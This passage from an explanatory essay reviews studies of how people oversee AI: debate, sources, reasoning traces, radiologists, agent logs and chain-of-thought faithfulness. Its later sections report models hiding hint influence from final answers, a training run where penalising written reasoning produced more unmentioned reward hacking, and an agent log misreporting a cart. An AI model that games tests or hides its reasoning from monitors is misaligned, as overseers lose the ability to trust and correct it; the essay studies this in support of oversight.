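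In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments, gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes, and let them abstain. Without arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1% of the time. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4% of the time. Counter-arguments didn't help either, and none of these differences was significant. In both experiments, professional writers wrote the arguments and earned bonuses when judges believed them, so neither experiment involved a model that could be weaker or stronger than the judges.

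Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people question a language model in a chat window. For the stories, participants had five minutes per question and four possible answers:

| | Stories | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| People with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |

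The people were weaker than the model on both tasks, but people using the model did better than either alone, partly because of how they used it. For the stories, one participant's most reliable strategy was to ask the model for a quotation containing the answer and then check it against the text. On the exam questions, participants asked about each option in a new conversation to see whether the model's answers contradicted each other.

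The two sets of results are more consistent than the papers' titles suggest, since quotations helped in both. In Parrish and colleagues' experiments, people already had the quotations before they saw the arguments, so the arguments had less to add. Bowman and colleagues compared people who could obtain quotations with people who had only the story and a time limit.

On each task, Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants for doing far better alone than the other four. The person excluded from the stories task scored 89% and the person excluded from the exam questions scored 84%, both well above the model. Excluding them suited a study of how people can supervise AI stronger than they are, but it means that the gain of about ten points over the model can't be used to predict how much a reviewer of a weaker AI would gain.

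### Sources

Later studies also support giving people sources rather than reasons. According to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including the wrong ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Explanations could also reduce reliance on wrong answers when they contained visible inconsistencies.

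*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 208 crowd workers checked factual claims with an AI's help. Some saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, some saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and some saw only a number for the uncertainty. Everyone could open the documents the AI had used. Participants overwhelmingly named those documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. People who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while the others were more likely to read the documents.

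These findings concern reliance and perceived usefulness, and don't establish whether the people or the model knew more. Perceived usefulness was a poor guide to accuracy in the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People can also trust a statement more just because it comes with a source. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated the accuracy of a chatbot's statements at 2.55 on average when they came with citations, 2.44 with code and 0.93 with neither. These ratings measure what people believed, so a citation to the wrong page could also raise them if nobody opened it.

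### Reasoning traces and two-sided arguments

Palod and colleagues tested what happens when people have almost no way to check an AI's answers. They gave each of 125 high school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. A language model, DeepSeek R1, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Most could not have solved the problems quickly, if at all, so the AI was probably stronger than they were, even though the researchers had fixed its accuracy at 50%.

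There were five groups of 25. The last column divides the second by the third, which gives the ratio t/f from the section on verification:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
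| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

In the paper's table, people who saw reasoning traces accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation, but many more right ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. These results don't support the abstract's conclusion that traces make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct.

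Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments for and against, which led people to accept wrong answers least often. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, and chance would fairly often produce a seven-point gap. The ratios are also all low. Under the earlier formula, a person who is right 80% of the time needs a ratio above 4 to benefit from an AI that is right half the time.

Some participants said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, so their position was closer to that of a person reviewing a weaker AI. They correctly judged 80.0% of answers when they saw only the answer, and between 61.5% and 79.2% with an explanation, depending on the kind. These groups were probably small, since the researchers had chosen people unlikely to know the answers, but the results don't suggest that explanations help people who already know the answer.

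Participants were also poor judges of which text described the model's reasoning. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written that argument afterwards. They said the same of the full trace in 56.5% of cases. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

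### Expert reviewers

Experts have more knowledge to check the reasons against. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

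Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasons were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis. These gains don't show whether GPT-4 was weaker than the radiologists working alone.

Better diagnoses may account for part of the advantage, since GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasons and on 75% when it didn't. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for GPT-4's errors and still found an advantage for the step-by-step reasons. But they found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases where all versions were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists scored 94.0% on those cases with the reasons, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 95.8% with the list. This restriction also removed the cases where the AI's help had mattered most.

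Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasons help doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses give this little support. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasons. Without reasons, they followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. When the model listed alternative diagnoses, radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion at least 63% of the time, so the alternatives evidently didn't prompt enough doubt.

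In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and experts then checked the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. Because the errors were artificial, these results don't show whether the experts were better judges than the AI.

*EduPanel* also reports that experts often recognised a bad AI rating without changing their own. An expert who recognises that the AI is wrong has no reason to change a rating, so this is not a failure. The experts missed many errors, but few of the errors affected their own judgments. Where the AI was wrong, they revised 21% of their 312 ratings, and 17% of those revisions (about 11 ratings) were misdirected. Where the AI was right, they made constructive changes to 16% of 960 ratings, or about 154.

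### Reviewing an agent's work

An agent may take dozens of steps to book a ticket or write a report, and the record of those steps can be too long to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 12 people each on Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, employees of a technology company gave the agent everyday tasks and could read its log, edit its plan and take over the browser.

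One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. So did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and one of nine attempts to order a pizza. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list of the task's requirements. The third study tested a new interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). People who accepted wrong answers often said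 the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

The studies did not measure how well people did these tasks alone. Most adults could price an aquarium pass correctly if they took the time, so the agent was probably weaker than the reviewers on some tasks. The reviewers still missed the agent's errors because they were reading about the work instead of doing it themselves.

The form of the record matters too. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat log with a diagram in which people could inspect each step's inputs and outputs. In one task, the agent had sent relevant and irrelevant articles to the wrong places. Only 17% of the people with the chat log validated this task correctly, far fewer than with the diagram. Another error was in the user's own instructions, which left out a requirement. A reviewer who had forgotten the requirement could not discover this omission from any account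 of the agent's reasons.

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed in 72% of failed runs, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. About 63% of the failed runs therefore contained unused evidence. A summary written by the same agent would probably omit this evidence, since the agent had already passed over it, so a reviewer would do better to search the record of the run for evidence against the result.

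### Whether the written reasons are faithful

A reviewer who checks a quotation doesn't need to know whether it influenced the model. Someone trying to correct the model does. The early tests date from 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts that biased the answer, and found that models gave other reasons for it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues intervened on the reasoning itself, in four ways that *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises:

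- **Early answering.** They asked for the answer without the reasoning. If it stayed the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
- **Adding mistakes.** They inserted an error. If the model was using the reasoning, the answer should often change.
- **Paraphrasing.** They reworded the reasoning. If only its meaning mattered, the answer should stay the same.
- **Filler.** They replaced the reasoning with meaningless text. If the answer survived, the model hadn't needed the content.

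Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended the work to models trained to reason at length before answering. In a common test of such models, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which reviews this research, cites rates below 20% for how often models mention the hint in these cases.

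More recent results vary widely depending on whether one checks the reasoning trace or the final answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and 0.0% of its final answers. Two other models acknowledged them in 97.8% of traces and in 3.0% and 5.3% of answers. A loan officer who sees only the final answer would therefore miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its trace. The measurement is also uncertain, since one automated judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning in the study as faithful and another method rated 82.6%.

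Models also give unfaithful reasons in ordinary use, without artificial hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. It found many varied cases of unfaithful reasoning, and others in which the reasoning left out an important part of the decision. It also cites earlier work in which a model could answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" A reviewer can run a similar test on a loan file by changing only the postcode.

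Faithful reasons can still lead to wrong answers. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between overall faithfulness and correctness across models and datasets. One component of its faithfulness measure was higher for one model's wrong answers than for its right ones, but this link was weaker in other models. Testing faithfulness therefore can't replace checking the answer.

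Reviewers may also have less reasoning to read in the future. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning.

### Editing a step and running the model again

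The quickest correction is to change the faulty step and let the model continue from there. Suppose the loan officer knows that the applicant's income has risen from 2,000 to 2,600. The officer changes the figure, deletes everything after it and reruns the model. Debt payments are now 40% of income, below the bank's limit of 45%, so the model should reconsider the refusal.

If it still refuses, either the other reasons were enough or the model wasn't relying on the calculation. This edit reverses Lanham and colleagues' test, because it removes a mistake instead of adding one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also inserts errors into reasoning, and argues that how much the reasoning affects the answer depends on the difficulty of the task. If a model could do a task without written reasoning, editing a step may not change the answer much. Edits are more likely to work on tasks that are hard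 for it, which is also where a weaker AI most needs correction.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the edit was right. Participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues found that the model reliably accepted corrections, including some based on the participants' own misunderstandings. Models may be less compliant now, but a reviewer should still treat a model's agreement with a correction as weak evidence. A payslip that confirms the new income would be stronger evidence.

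Being able to edit a model's written steps doesn't help people who miss the error, as many of Magentic-UI's users did. Editing a step also fixes only one case, as does correcting a concept in a bottleneck model.

### Storing corrections for later cases

Software can store a correction and reuse it in similar cases. Bhavana Dalvi and colleagues built such a system, TeachMe, described in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (2022). It answers a question with a chain of reasoning. If the answer is wrong, the user supplies a fact that the system lacked or ignored. TeachMe doesn't change the model itself, but adds the fact to a memory and can recall it for later questions.

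In the loan case, the officer could store the earlier rule about defaults during an illness as a sentence, which is easy to read, edit or delete. There is no simple way to delete one lesson from a trained network. But the stored correction affects later decisions only if the software retrieves it for the right applicants. The software might fail to retrieve it for a file that mentions "surgery" instead of "illness", or retrieve it for an applicant whose illness came years after the defaults.

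The researchers first used a simulated teacher to test whether corrections carry over to new questions. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, the teacher supplied the central fact from the correct proof. The researchers then measured accuracy on hidden questions, with no further teaching. The simulated teacher is unusually good because it always supplies the relevant fact and never states it too broadly. A real user might generalise from a single case, and the memory would then apply that mistake to other questions.

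The simulated teacher did nothing when the answer was right, on the assumption that the reasoning was right too, so it never corrected a bad reason behind a right answer.

### Training on the decision or on the reasons

Developers can also use corrections to train the model further, so that it no longer needs a reminder. Bowman and colleagues suggest that the answers people reach with a model's help could be used for this training, but they did not test the idea. Training can reward or penalise the model's decision, such as whether to lend, or the text it writes about that decision, and this choice is critical.

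An accident at Google shows the risk of penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's safety work on the model. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

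| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it would have taken 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only slightly, from 89 to 80.

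In a comparable run, Google calculated the penalty without using the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty on the text therefore probably caused the drop. It was one small run, so the exact figures may not hold for other models. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Penalties on feature attributions had a milder form of this problem, since they sometimes improved the heat map more than the model. Those explanations are calculated from the network, so the network has to change before they can, but a language model can learn to leave a sentence out of its written reasons and still make the same decision.

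Suppose the loan officer finds "The applicant lives in a high-risk postcode" among the reasons for several refusals. If developers penalise that sentence, the model may stop writing it but still refuse the same people, and the next officer won't be able to see why. To correct the decision, developers could train the model on pairs of files that differ only in postcode and have the same right answer, without penalising the reasoning. They could then change the postcodes in new files to see whether any recommendations change.
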